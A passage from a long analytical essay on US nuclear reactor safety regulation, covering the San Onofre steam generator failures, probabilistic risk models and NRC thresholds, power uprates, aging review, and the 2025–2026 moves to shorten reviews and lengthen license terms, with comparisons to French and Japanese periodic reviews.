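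Critics argued that Edison should have sought a license amendment. Fairewinds, in *San Onofre Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented*, cited a report that Edison had made a strategic decision to avoid the more thorough amendment review. But since 1989, owners of 53 plants had replaced steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59 without an amendment, compared with six that first obtained one.

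Those figures come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The inspector general found that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009, when its inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation as one of 35 samples. Experts who later read the same documents found unsupported conclusions and changes to analysis methods that Edison had not listed. The NRC no longer had enough information to determine whether Edison had needed a license amendment.

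Senior officials disagreed. The former head of the NRC's regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable" given what the agency now knew. He thought reviewers would have questioned a design that allowed up to 95 percent steam by volume in part of the generator, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent. The former director of the office that regulates reactors said the 50.59 process would not have prevented the leak and was not meant to stop an owner from buying bad equipment. He was discussing Edison's evaluation under that rule, so his comment doesn't settle whether a full license review would have found the flaw.

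In the NRC staff's own review, Dapas and colleagues supported the existing rule. They concluded that the error arose during design and that Edison did not recognize it, so the 50.59 evaluation could not account for it. The NRC (2015) said in a blog post that the process was appropriate for replacing large components.

But the staff also found that San Onofre's steam conditions appeared to be outside the range in which other replacement generators had worked well. They planned new guidance under which reviewers would first compare a design with proven ones, then examine it in detail if it fell outside their range. Under that guidance, reviewers would probably have examined San Onofre's design in detail.

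I think a prior review would have improved the odds of finding the flaw without making it certain.

If reviewers had asked about the high steam content, they would have received answers based on the same faulty code, with stability ratios that looked safe. They would have had to run their own calculation to find the error, as the NRC did after the leak. The NRC reviewed the Quad Cities uprate in advance but missed the threat to the dryers because its reviewers were concentrating on other equipment.

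### What operation reveals, and at what cost

A running plant is subject to effects that nobody included in the calculations, such as resonance in a branch pipe or a slightly loose fit between a bar and a tube. Operation can also reveal differences between units that look identical on paper, such as the two at San Onofre.

A period without trouble is limited evidence that a changed plant is sound. Quad Cities 2 ran for about three months before its steam dryer first failed, and for nine months after the first repair before it failed again. San Onofre 2 completed a full operating cycle without a leak, although its steam generators were prone to the same instability as Unit 3's. Damage builds up before anyone notices it, so owners learn more by measuring the load directly or inspecting early.

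Dapas and colleagues note that fluid-elastic instability can destroy a steam generator tube within days or months, too quickly and unpredictably for scheduled inspections to manage. Designers therefore have to rule it out before the generator enters service. For a new design, a mockup test can reveal a mistake while they can still change the drawings.

Raising power in steps works well for an uprate because operators can return to a level at which the plant has already run safely. They cannot return to an old steam generator once it has been replaced. An owner could start a new generator at reduced power and inspect it after a few months, but the plant would produce less electricity in that time, and the results might not hold at full power. Edison proposed something similar for Unit 2 only after the damage had occurred, and nobody found out whether it would have worked.

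Because Exelon discovered the dryer problems at Quad Cities during operation, it had to shut down three times for repairs, run at reduced power for periods and install two new dryers. At San Onofre, discovering problems during operation contributed to the permanent closure of two large reactors about nine years before their licenses were due to expire.

The public also bore some risk while the damage went unnoticed. A break in a steam line at San Onofre would have put extra stress on the worn tubes. The NRC team's preliminary estimate was that, if such a break would have ruptured the tubes, the damage raised the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material by about four in a million per year. Edison expected to show that the tubes would have held if operators followed their emergency procedures.

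## Risk models: what they add and what they assume

Figures like the four in a million per year at San Onofre come from probabilistic risk assessments. Unlike a design-basis analysis, these assessments also cover accidents in which more equipment fails than the designers allowed for.

### From a fault to a yearly frequency

Analysts start with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Some branches end with the fuel cooled and others with core damage. A fault tree then breaks each system failure into its possible causes, such as a pump that doesn't start or a valve left shut. Analysts also need success criteria, which specify how much equipment must work, and how soon, to keep the fuel cool.

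Suppose a plant loses its feedwater once every ten years. Either of two backup pumps can replace it, and each fails one time in 100. If both fail, operators must lower the reactor's pressure so that other pumps can deliver water, and one time in 100 they don't do it soon enough. If the two pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000:

0.1 per year × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.1 core damage accidents per million years

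Identical pumps can also fail together, for example if a technician makes the same mistake on both. If such a common cause disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the estimated frequency is about 11 times higher, at 1.1 per million years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well analysts know what the pumps have in common.

Analysts add up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that lead to core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency. They then estimate the large early release frequency, which is how often core damage would lead to a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate.

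### The NRC's thresholds

Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes how owners may use these results to support a change to their plant's licensing basis. The current version dates from January 2018 (NRC, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, 2018).

| Increase in core damage frequency (per million reactor-years) | Increase in large early release frequency (per million reactor-years) | How the NRC treats the change |
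|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Less than 0.1 | Very small; the owner need not calculate the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Small; the owner must show that the totals are below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
| More than 10 | More than 1 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

The NRC treats these boundaries as approximate because the models are approximate, and it reviews a change more intensively the closer the model's result is to a boundary. Several changes could each fall below the first threshold and still add up, so the agency expects an owner's model to include the effects of earlier changes.

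Besides meeting the thresholds, an owner seeking approval must preserve defense in depth and show that the plant still meets its engineering codes and acceptance limits. The NRC does not let owners rely on risk results alone to show a reasonable balance among the layers of defense, because a model cannot include failures that nobody has foreseen.

### Less time for operators after an uprate

At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, an extended uprate raised the thermal power limit for each of two boiling-water reactors by 13 percent, from 3,489 to 3,952 MWt. The owner, PPL, estimated that Unit 1's core damage frequency would rise about 6 percent, from 1.76 to 1.86 per million years. That increase of 0.1 per million years is a tenth of the threshold below which an increase counts as very small.

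Most of the increase in estimated risk came from operators having less time to act, which makes mistakes more likely. The NRC staff's safety evaluation shows that PPL recalculated the time available for each action and the chance that operators would fail.

| Operator action at Susquehanna | Minutes available, before and after | Chance of failure, before and after (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Control the reactor's water level | 15 → 13 | 1.0 → 1.5 |
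| Start emergency pumps by hand after a small pipe break | 18 → 16 | 2.7 → 3.4 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure by hand in most accidents | 25 → 22 | 0.047 → 0.076 |
| Block automatic pressure reduction if the control rods fail to insert | 6 → 5 | 8.3 → 12 |

Some of these error rates rose by half or more, but each action matters in only some accident sequences, so the total risk rose much less. The staff warned that the small changes in time and error rates "should not be taken literally," because the methods behind them are uncertain.

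At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, a 15 percent uprate raised the estimated core damage frequency from 14.4 to 15.1 per million years, an increase of 5.1 percent, again mainly because operators would have less time to respond. According to the NRC, TVA relied on an evaluation of typical boiling-water reactors to conclude that a 5 percent uprate at Browns Ferry in the late 1990s would not change the core damage frequency.

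The power uprate at Nine Mile Point left operators less time to act in one fire scenario, but a change of criterion offset the loss on paper. If a fire forces operators out of the control room, they must lower the reactor's pressure from a remote panel. Under the old analysis, they had to act before the water fell below the top of the fuel. For the uprate, the owner instead required the cladding to stay below 1,500°F. The time allowed rose from 10 to 13.4 minutes, even though the water would now fall faster. The NRC reports that the estimated chance of failure still rose, from 1.2 to 4.4 percent.

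### What the uprate models left out

Both estimates cover only accidents that begin inside the plant and leave out most of the risk from fires and earthquakes. Nine Mile Point had no full risk model for fires or earthquakes, so its owner argued in general terms that the uprate would have little effect on those risks. The increase it calculated, 0.74 per million years, was already three quarters of the first threshold.

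At Susquehanna, the omitted risks may be much larger than the ones in the main estimate. PPL had not calculated how often earthquakes would cause core damage, so the NRC staff roughly estimated less than 20 such accidents per million years. For fires, PPL estimated 0.9 per million years if automatic systems and staff could put them out, and 26.7 if they could not. Even the higher values leave the total well below the NRC's ceiling of 100. The uprate barely changed the fire results, partly because PPL added a backup valve to the system that cools the plant in an emergency.

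The NRC staff argued that many errors in a model have little effect on estimates of how much an uprate changes the risk. If analysts misjudge how reliably operators act, the mistake affects the risk figures both before and after the uprate, so much of it cancels out in the difference. This reasoning is good for errors unrelated to power, but it doesn't help if higher power causes a failure that the analysts have left out.

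In its main estimate, PPL assumed that the uprate would not make equipment less reliable or accidents more frequent. The staff found this reasonable as long as the equipment stayed within its ratings and PPL kept monitoring it. A risk model that made the same assumption about the steam dryers at Quad Cities would not have predicted their failures.

PPL tested its assumption by modeling more shutdowns in the first year at higher power, when new equipment is most likely to cause trouble, and doubling the frequency of pipe breaks to allow for faster erosion. Together, these changes raised Unit 1's estimated core damage frequency to 2.70 per million years, 45 percent above the main estimate for the uprated plant. That is 0.94 above the original 1.76, just under the limit for a very small change.

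The NRC did not base its approval on these figures. PPL still had to meet all the usual acceptance limits. The staff used the risk assessment to confirm that the uprate created no new weakness, and did not review the model in depth.

### Margin as a probability

A risk model usually classifies each outcome as either success or failure. If one pump is enough to keep the cladding below its temperature limit, the analysts count that branch as safe, whether the calculated peak is 1,500°F or 2,190°F. An uprate can therefore use up much of the margin without changing the core damage frequency.

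Engineers can avoid this by treating both the load and the strength as uncertain. Margin then becomes the probability that the load exceeds the strength. In a best-estimate analysis, engineers already calculate a range of possible peak temperatures, but they compare it with a fixed limit. Here they compare it with the range of temperatures at which the cladding might fail. If both ranges follow a bell curve, the distance between them in standard deviations is:

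(average strength − average load) ÷ √(σ_load² + σ_strength²)

Suppose that after a pipe break the cladding would reach 1,900°F on average, with a standard deviation of 80 degrees, and would fail at 2,500°F on average, with a standard deviation of 120 degrees. The averages are 600 degrees apart, or 4.2 times the combined standard deviation of 144 degrees. If the two temperatures are independent and normally distributed, the chance of failure is about 1.6 in 100,000.

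A task group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed a framework of this kind in the 2000s, and a follow-up project tried it on a hypothetical 10 percent uprate at the Zion plant in Illinois. Idaho National Laboratory has worked on a similar method. In one trial case, researchers simulated a boiling-water reactor that loses all alternating-current power. As in a best-estimate analysis, they ran the simulation many times with random inputs, such as when power returns, and counted the runs that ended in core damage. They could then repeat the runs at a higher reactor power. Here the load is the time needed to restore cooling, and the strength is the time before the fuel overheats, which gets shorter as power rises.

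The method's weakness is that its results depend on rare extremes, for which there is little data. In the cladding example, raising the standard deviation of the failure temperature from 120 to 150 degrees makes failure about 13 times more likely. The NRC staff's vessel calculations were similarly sensitive to the choice of embrittlement formula.

### Longer life, higher power and higher burnup together

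The method is most useful when several changes affect the same accident. Many owners want to run old plants longer, at higher power and with fuel that produces more energy before it is removed. Most of the NRC's approved safety methods cover fuel only up to a burnup (energy produced) of 62 gigawatt-days per metric ton of uranium, and the NRC expects requests to go higher. Such fuel would need up to about 10 percent uranium-235, compared with the present standard of 5 percent. At high burnup, pellets can break into fragments, which may move inside the cladding or escape if the cladding bursts. The NRC proposed requirements to address this fragmentation in July 2026.

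In the cladding example, higher power could raise the average peak temperature by 150 degrees. Higher burnup could lower the average failure temperature by the same amount, because the cladding has had longer to corrode. Operating the plant for longer could make pipe breaks more frequent.

| Case (invented values) | Pipe breaks per million years | Chance that cladding fails in a break | Cladding failures per billion years |
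|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 10 | 0.0016 percent | 0.16 |
| Longer life | 20 | 0.0016 percent | 0.32 |
| Higher power | 10 | 0.09 percent | 9 |
| Higher burnup | 10 | 0.09 percent | 9 |
| All three | 20 | 1.9 percent | 375 |

Together, the three changes add about 375 failures per billion years, roughly 20 times the 18 or so they add when taken separately. Yet the average peak temperature never exceeds 2,050°F, so a calculation based on it would meet the 2,200°F limit in every row.

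Actual reviews overlap somewhat. Owners use the uprated power to project how brittle the vessel will become, and they analyze new fuel at the power the reactor will run at. But renewal, uprates and new fuel each have their own application and acceptance limits. An up-to-date risk model can account for all three together only if analysts put their combined effects into it. If they keep the old failure rates for aging pipes and the old success criteria for the fuel, the model will leave out most of the increase in the table.

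### Choosing parts for aging review

When the NRC revised its renewal rule in 1995, Illinois wanted owners to use risk models to find equipment that the rule would otherwise leave out. The agency declined because plants' licensing bases consisted largely of fixed engineering requirements and no rules controlled the quality of each plant's risk model (Federal Register, 1995). It said that owners could use the models to set priorities, but could not rely on probabilistic arguments alone to show that they were managing aging adequately.

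Illinois also warned that the models could narrow the NRC's focus and shrink the maintenance programs that the renewal rule relied on to detect aging. The NRC replied that risk results might narrow the focus or broaden it, and that it would not use them to excuse poor aging management.

The changes that the NRC (2026) proposed on July 1 would let applicants use risk information to decide which parts need an aging review and how to show that they will manage the aging. The agency could also use it to judge whether an owner's actions, or decision to take none, are adequate. NRC staff have used risk information since April 2024 to decide how closely to review renewal applications, according to the agency's *License Renewal Roadmap*.

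The NRC now attributes its 1995 decision to concerns about the quality of data and models, and argues that standards, data and its own reviews have since improved. That answers much of the original objection, but it does not settle whether the models represent aging well, which matters most in a renewal.

Passive parts such as pipes and vessels rarely fail, so risk models often give them a small share of the total risk. An owner could cite that small share to argue that many of them need no aging review. The NRC cautions in the proposal that these parts' good record "does not guarantee their future performance over extended operating periods." New kinds of damage may appear, known kinds may speed up, and aging may weaken several parts at once. Applicants therefore could not drop a part from review solely because similar parts have been reliable. The NRC has drafted guidance on what else they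 would have to show.

If a type of part has never failed in 3,000 reactor-years, analysts can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 years. If only 30 of those reactor-years came from plants older than 55, analysts can be equally confident only that parts in plants that old fail less than about once in ten years. An analyst who applies the first figure to a 70-year-old pipe assumes that age makes no difference, an assumption the aging review is supposed to check.

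## Who reviews the case, and how often it is reopened

Owners prepare nearly all the evidence for a renewal or an uprate, including calculations, test results, inspection records and risk models. NRC staff review it and inspect the plant. The ACRS may give advice, opponents may ask for a hearing, and courts may hear appeals. Since 2025 the NRC has been shortening these checks, and it now proposes to let a renewal last twice as long.

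### Staff reviews and site inspections

When an owner applies for a renewal, NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. Specialists then read it, examine the supporting documents and send the owner written questions. Inspectors visit the plant to see whether the equipment and aging programs match the application. The staff publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation. As the added years of operation approach, inspectors return to check that the owner has kept its commitments. They often come during a refueling shutdown, when they can observe work that can't be done at full power.

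Uprates go through the same process as other license amendments. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Power Uprate Program* found that staff were often satisfied with that process, but it listed the inspection procedure for uprates among the matters needing management's attention.

Renewal reviews cover only passive parts, so the NRC relies on everyday oversight to catch aging in active parts such as pumps, valves and motors. In October 2013 the inspector general called the NRC's oversight of this aging "not focused or coordinated," according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #157*. The agency had not systematically evaluated what such oversight required since it set up its present inspection program in 2000. The audit weakened one of the reasons for leaving active parts out of renewal reviews, though it did not show that more pumps were failing.

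The NRC recently approved what the law firm Morgan Lewis describes as the most substantial changes to that inspection program since it began. The changes affect the baseline inspections that every plant receives and how inspectors screen their findings. The renewal rule relies on this program, so weakening the program would also weaken the case for a narrow renewal review.

### The 2007 audit of renewal reviews

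By 2007 the NRC had renewed the licenses of more than 40 reactors. That September, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) examined how the staff conducted and documented the reviews. The auditors considered the process comprehensive overall, but judged that more than 97 percent of the 458 passages they sampled from the staff's reports did not fully support the staff's conclusions. Some passages repeated the owner's application almost word for word, so a reader could not tell whether a reviewer had tested the owner's claim or copied it.

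The auditors also found that reviewers differed in how they checked a plant's operating history. Some searched for past problems themselves, while others relied on what the owner gave them. An owner may leave out or misjudge the most important events, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. The NRC had also done too little planning for the inspections that follow a renewal, although the first plants would pass 40 years of operation in 2009.

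The NRC staff commented on a draft in July 2007 and sent the inspector general a corrective action plan on October 30. Most of the corrections were due by the end of April or September 2008, according to a filing by the state of Vermont that the NRC published. In the meantime, the inspector general expected the staff to apply new report-writing guidance to pending applications. Vermont wanted the staff to recheck their review of Vermont Yankee before publishing it.

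In January 2008, groups opposing renewals at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Indian Point asked the NRC to halt all renewals until someone independent had analyzed the process. Pilgrim Watch and the New England Coalition joined them. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, said no other groups were challenging renewals at the time. The Commission denied the petition that October. It thought the audit criticized how the staff had documented their work, rather than showing that the reviews were unsound.

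The audit can't settle that question, because a careful reviewer may write a poor report. But the report is the public's main evidence of what the reviewer did, and a copied passage is not evidence of an independent check.

### Outside advice and public hearings

Congress made the ACRS a permanent body to give the commissioners technical advice from outside the staff. The law requires the committee to review applications for new reactors and proposed safety standards. The NRC added license renewals through its own rule, 10 CFR 54.25, which requires the agency to send every renewal application to the committee. The committee then publishes a report.

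The committee cannot block a license. Its influence is clearest in the uprate disputes over containment pressure, which led the staff to change their guidance. In renewal cases it has usually agreed with the staff. That could mean that the staff's reviews were good or that the committee added little, and the record doesn't clearly show which.

Opponents can test the evidence more directly in a hearing. To get one, they must show that the decision could affect them. They must also raise a specific dispute within the scope of the review and support it with facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, usually made up of one judge trained in law and two in technical fields, then hears the case. After a hearing on Seabrook's concrete, the board tightened the monitoring.

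Hearings can take years, but they seldom keep a plant from running. If an owner applies for renewal at least five years before the plant's license expires, the license remains in force until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2 ran under this rule from 2013 to 2018. The review of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts lasted more than six years, and the plant operated throughout. A slow hearing costs the owner money and prolongs uncertainty, and any improvements opponents win may come only after the original license term has ended.

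### The 2022 reversal on environmental reviews

Cases brought by opponents led to one of the largest corrections to the NRC's work on 80-year licenses. The correction concerned environmental law rather than the strength of any plant's equipment.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. For license renewals, the NRC wrote a generic environmental impact statement that resolves issues common to all plants, and it adds a supplement for each site. Once the NRC adopts the generic conclusions in a rule, opponents cannot dispute them in a hearing on an individual plant without a waiver.

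The 2013 edition of the NRC's generic environmental impact statement for license renewal focused on first renewals, which extend a license from 40 to 60 years. NRC staff nevertheless relied on it for second renewals, and the agency granted 80-year licenses to Turkey Point in Florida in December 2019 and Peach Bottom in March 2020 on that basis. The Commission endorsed this use in April 2020. In February 2022, after its membership had changed, it reversed itself by a 2–1 vote and held that the statement covered only first renewals.

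The Commission left the new licenses in force but shortened them to expire at year 60 until the staff completed a proper review. None of the reactors had yet run for 50 years, so none had to shut down. But the decision delayed other applications. Oconee's owner applied for a second renewal in June 2021 and did not receive it until March 2025.

The NRC staff rewrote the generic statement to cover second renewals and issued it in August 2024. The NRC restored Turkey Point's later expiration dates the next month. It published a draft supplement for Peach Bottom in May 2025. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club challenged the draft that July in their *Hearing Request, Petition to Intervene, and Request to Hold Proceeding in Abeyance* (2025).

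The same groups were already challenging the generic statement in court. Beyond Nuclear (2025), which campaigns against nuclear power, dates their petition to October 7, 2024. The groups argued that the NRC had not adequately considered how aging parts and climate change affect the risk of an accident that damages the core. At the hearing in October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk instead of "the risk to come," according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025).

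On July 21, 2026, Millett and two other judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously denied the petition (Garcia, 2026). The court held that aging and climate change were not themselves environmental impacts that the NRC had to study, according to ELR's *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). The relevant impacts were those of severe accidents, and the NRC had studied the likelihood and consequences of such accidents.

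Farah (2026), in *Appeals court backs NRC on climate, aging risks for nuclear plants*, reports that the court called its role "substantially deferential." The court was following a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limited how closely judges examine environmental reviews. The judges found the NRC's treatment reasonable and within its expertise, but did not themselves estimate the risk of running a plant for 80 years. Beyond Nuclear (2026) said the ruling lets the NRC ignore the effects of a harsher climate, and the groups promised to keep challenging long license extensions.

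### Reviews in a year or less

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set firm deadlines for its decisions. Under the order, the NRC should take no more than a year to decide on an application to keep an existing reactor running. The agency had aimed to complete second renewals in 18 months but often missed that target. According to ANS, it finished the 2026 reviews for Robinson and Hatch in 12 months or less.

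| Application | Time from application to approval |
|---|---|
| Oconee, second renewal (2025) | About 45 months |
| Robinson and Hatch, second renewals (2026) | 12 months or less |
| Vermont Yankee, extended uprate (2006) | About 30 months |
| Browns Ferry, extended uprate (2017) | About 23 months |
| Current target, measurement uprate | 6 months |
| Current target, stretch uprate | 9 months |
| Current target, extended uprate | 12 months |

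Some of this gain comes from better preparation. The staff have now reviewed second renewals for 25 reactors, using a catalog of accepted programs for managing aging. Owners can also copy applications that succeeded. Oconee's review was unusually long because of the environmental reversal. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, said that the one-year schedule depends on a high-quality application and good communication, and that complications could slow a review.

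The new targets are harder to meet for extended uprates because technical questions can take a long time to answer. Twenty months after it applied, TVA was still explaining to the ACRS how Browns Ferry would manage without relying on containment pressure. With a 12-month target, reviewers who find a problem in the tenth month must resolve it quickly, attach a condition to the approval or miss the deadline. Vermont Yankee's stepwise power increase shows that a condition can work well, but only if reviewers know which measurements to require.

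The NRC also wants faster hearings. Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) describes a March proposal that covers hearings on license renewals as well as new reactors. Boards would start a hearing as early as possible after accepting a challenge and finish it within a few months. The parties would exchange fewer documents before the hearing, and appeals would move faster. Independent legal and technical judges would still preside. The agency estimated that the changes would save it and the participants $51.7 million over five years.

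A shorter schedule will probably be harder on opponents, who often have to find and pay an expert, than on owners and the NRC, whose permanent staff already know the case. The NRC argues that its changes preserve due process and reduce the burden on everyone, and an opponent with little money may benefit from a cheaper hearing. A separate NRC rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), covers hearings the agency must hold on new reactors even if nobody objects, so it does not affect renewals.

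### A smaller role for the ACRS

The executive order also directed the NRC to reduce the ACRS's functions to the minimum required by law. According to the NRC, that minimum is the review of new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, although the Commission may refer other matters to the committee. In a March 2023 report that predates the order, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which promotes advanced reactors, urged the Commission to focus the committee on novel and safety-significant issues and recommended fewer duplicate meetings.

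In November 2026 the NRC announced a direct final rule on its advisory committee's role. Such a rule takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. According to the announcement, published by Newsroom America as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The announcement does not mention license renewals.

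The detail about renewals comes from an investor newsletter article, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). It reports that the rule, published November 17 as 91 FR 73647, deletes 10 CFR 54.25, so the committee would review a renewal only if the Commission asked. The committee would also need the Commission's approval to start a general study of its own. Comments are due by December 17, and the rule would take effect on February 1, 2027.

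The savings Gayed cites from the rule are modest, although he calls the committee's review a bottleneck. The NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel on each of 85 future renewals. The hours saved per renewal are about a fifth of the 425 staff hours the agency estimated for reviewing Oconee's pressure-temperature limits alone. Ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of NRC safety research would save far more time, 73,100 hours.

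The change could still shorten reviews, since staff would no longer have to prepare for the committee's meetings and wait for its letter, but the NRC would lose a public review by experts independent of the staff. Most renewals probably do not need that review. It is hard to decide in advance which ones do, because the staff would have to recognize an unusual case before anyone outside the staff had examined it. Seabrook's concrete, for example, looked like an ordinary groundwater question at first.

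### From 20 added years to 40

The NRC's July 2026 proposal covers much more than existing plants. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) lists 17 main provisions, on subjects including construction, siting, quality assurance, emergency planning and new fuels. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." The agency estimates that it and the industry would save $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year.

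For plants already running, one of the largest changes is the 40-year renewal term. The NRC chose a 20-year term in 1991, partly so that it could reassess aging at each renewal, but said it might lengthen the term once it had more experience and more confidence in owners' programs. The agency now believes it has both, and says it has found no fundamental gap in knowledge that owners could not deal with under existing procedures.

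The NRC notes that a renewed license doesn't guarantee that a plant will run until the license expires. Owners have to keep inspecting, and a plant that develops a serious problem may have to close early. On this view, the license term only sets a maximum, and the aging-management programs provide the protection.

The proposal would also drop the rule that owners may apply for renewal no more than 20 years before their license expires. The NRC set this limit so that a plant would have enough operating experience to reveal aging problems before its owner applied, but it has already exempted several plants. Together with the longer term, the change would let the NRC approve operation much further into the future.

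| Renewal | Earliest application (plant's age) | New expiration date (plant's age) | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, present rule | 20 | 60 | 40 years |
| Second, present rule | 40 | 80 | 40 years |
| First, proposed rule | Any time before 40 | 80 | Nearly 80 years |
| Second, proposed rule, after a 20-year first renewal | 40 | 100 | 60 years |
| Third, proposed rule, after two 20-year renewals | 60 | 120 | 60 years |

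A new reactor could in theory receive approval for its eightieth year soon after it starts up. The NRC recognizes that a new design may use unfamiliar materials, and would expect the owner to explain how to deal with the uncertainty. For older designs, the agency relies on experience from the whole fleet, which is still sparse beyond year 50.

### A license that waits

A 40-year renewal would also take effect differently. A renewed license now replaces the old one immediately and includes its remaining years. The Atomic Energy Act limits any single license to 40 years, so the NRC could not add 40 years to those remaining years. The new license would instead begin when the old one expires.

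Suppose the NRC renews a license when a plant is 45 years old and its current license runs to year 60. The new license would take effect 15 years later and run to year 100. In the meantime, the owner might replace equipment, raise the plant's power or change its safety analyses, so the proposal would require owners to update the new license before it takes effect.

The NRC has not settled how to enforce commitments that fall due before a renewed license takes effect. At present, it can make a new aging program a condition of the renewed license because that license is already in force. A license that has not yet begun cannot bind the owner in the same way, and the agency asked the public for ideas.

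The NRC has not required aging programs for equipment installed after a renewal review, because that equipment would not serve for more than 40 years before the license expired. But a pipe installed at year 50 in a plant that runs to year 100 would be 50 years old by then. The proposal would apply the aging requirements to such parts if the owner installed them before the added years began.

The NRC also wants owners to submit less information. After a renewal, owners would update only a summary of their aging programs in the plant's safety report and keep the full evaluation of newly identified equipment available for inspectors. People outside the NRC would then see less of the evidence, and the 2007 audit found that NRC staff had often failed to explain their conclusions in their own reports.

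### Objections and the state of the rule

Opponents such as Beyond Nuclear object even to 80-year licenses and see 100 years as more extreme. Vessel embrittlement supports a narrower concern about longer terms, because renewal is one of the few occasions when an owner must update its embrittlement projections. A 40-year term could also let owners who tie their last capsule test to the end of the current license postpone it further, unless the separate rule on capsule tests prevents this.

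A renewal review, or the preparation for one, can also expose problems that nobody was looking for, as at Seabrook and Yankee Rowe. The NRC can point out, however, that the damage at Indian Point and Davis-Besse was found outside any renewal review. A review every 20 years is too infrequent to catch fast damage, but it is valuable because it makes owners and regulators recheck assumptions that routine inspections don't examine.

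The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) has said little about the longer term. Its July 2026 letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, covers five topics, but not license renewal. The committee supported the proposal at a high level but warned that its breadth and the speed of the work could produce contradictions, and that removing prescriptive requirements could unintentionally create safety weaknesses.

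One of the five topics was the plan to let owners use risk models to decide whether a change needs NRC approval. An owner could treat a change as minimal if it added less than 0.5 core damage accidents and 0.05 large early releases per million reactor-years. Those limits are half the ones the NRC uses for a very small increase when it reviews a change itself. The owner would also have to judge whether enough safety margin and defense in depth remained, and the committee found little guidance for that judgment. Today, NRC staff check such judgments when owners apply for approval. The committee recommended that early inspections concentrate on the changes that owners approve for themselves.

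The public had 45 days to comment. The executive order called for the NRC to complete its revisions within 18 months, which ended in November 2026. The 40-year term remains a proposal until the agency publishes the final rule.

### Ten-year reviews in other countries

Many countries reopen a plant's safety case through a periodic safety review, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends about every ten years. The owner compares the plant with current standards and practices, lists the shortcomings, and proposes improvements. The IAEA's 2013 guide divides the review into 14 safety factors, many of which US license renewal does not cover.

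| Subject | IAEA safety factors | Treatment in a US renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Design; actual condition of equipment; qualification of equipment for accident conditions; aging | Aging of passive, long-lived parts, and qualification that depends on operating life |
| Safety analysis | Accident analysis; probabilistic risk assessment; hazards such as earthquakes and floods | Only calculations that assume an operating life |
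| Experience | The plant's safety performance; lessons from other plants and research | Experience that bears on aging |
| People and organization | Management and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Only procedures for the aging programs |
| Surroundings | Radiological impact on the environment | Covered in the environmental review |

The owner must then consider the 14 results together, because separate reviews can miss weaknesses that arise from a combination of factors. For example, a plant's aging, flood hazard and emergency procedures might each be acceptable, but the plant would still be weak if a flood would disable aging equipment that the procedures rely on.

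French licenses have no fixed expiration date. The operator, EDF, must review each reactor every ten years, and the regulator can set conditions for continued operation. In February 2021 the regulator approved general conditions for the 32 oldest operating reactors to run beyond 40 years. It did the same in 2025 for 20 larger ones. Each reactor also goes through its own inspection and review.

EDF has to show that these plants still meet their original requirements, and the regulator also wants their safety to come as close as reasonably possible to that of EDF's newest design. For the oldest group, EDF is adding another way to cool the containment and preparing the floor beneath the reactor so that melted fuel could spread out and cool there. A US renewal would not ordinarily require such improvements, because they go beyond the plant's licensing basis.

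Under a system Japan introduced in June 2025, once a reactor has run for 30 years, its owner needs the nuclear regulator's approval for a plan to manage aging, and must renew that approval at least every ten years. The industry ministry separately decides how long the plant may run. The basic limit is still 60 years, but owners can now exclude certain periods when the reactor was shut down, such as time spent waiting for safety reviews after the Fukushima accident. A reactor with ten years of excluded shutdowns could therefore run until it was 70 years old.

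### Why the United States has no ten-year review

The NRC argues that its everyday oversight continuously serves the same purpose as periodic safety reviews. In the late 1970s it began a one-time comparison of some of the oldest plants with the standards of the day, but it did not require such comparisons regularly.

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force recommended that owners reconfirm their plants' earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The agency ordered one reassessment, then chose to have its own staff track new information instead of requiring owners to repeat the exercise. This costs less and lets the staff respond at any time, but it depends on them noticing that something has changed. A ten-year deadline would require owners to look even if nobody suspected a problem.

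Ten-year reviews alone would not give the NRC the French regulator's influence. A review might find many differences from modern standards that the backfit rule would prevent the agency from ordering owners to correct.

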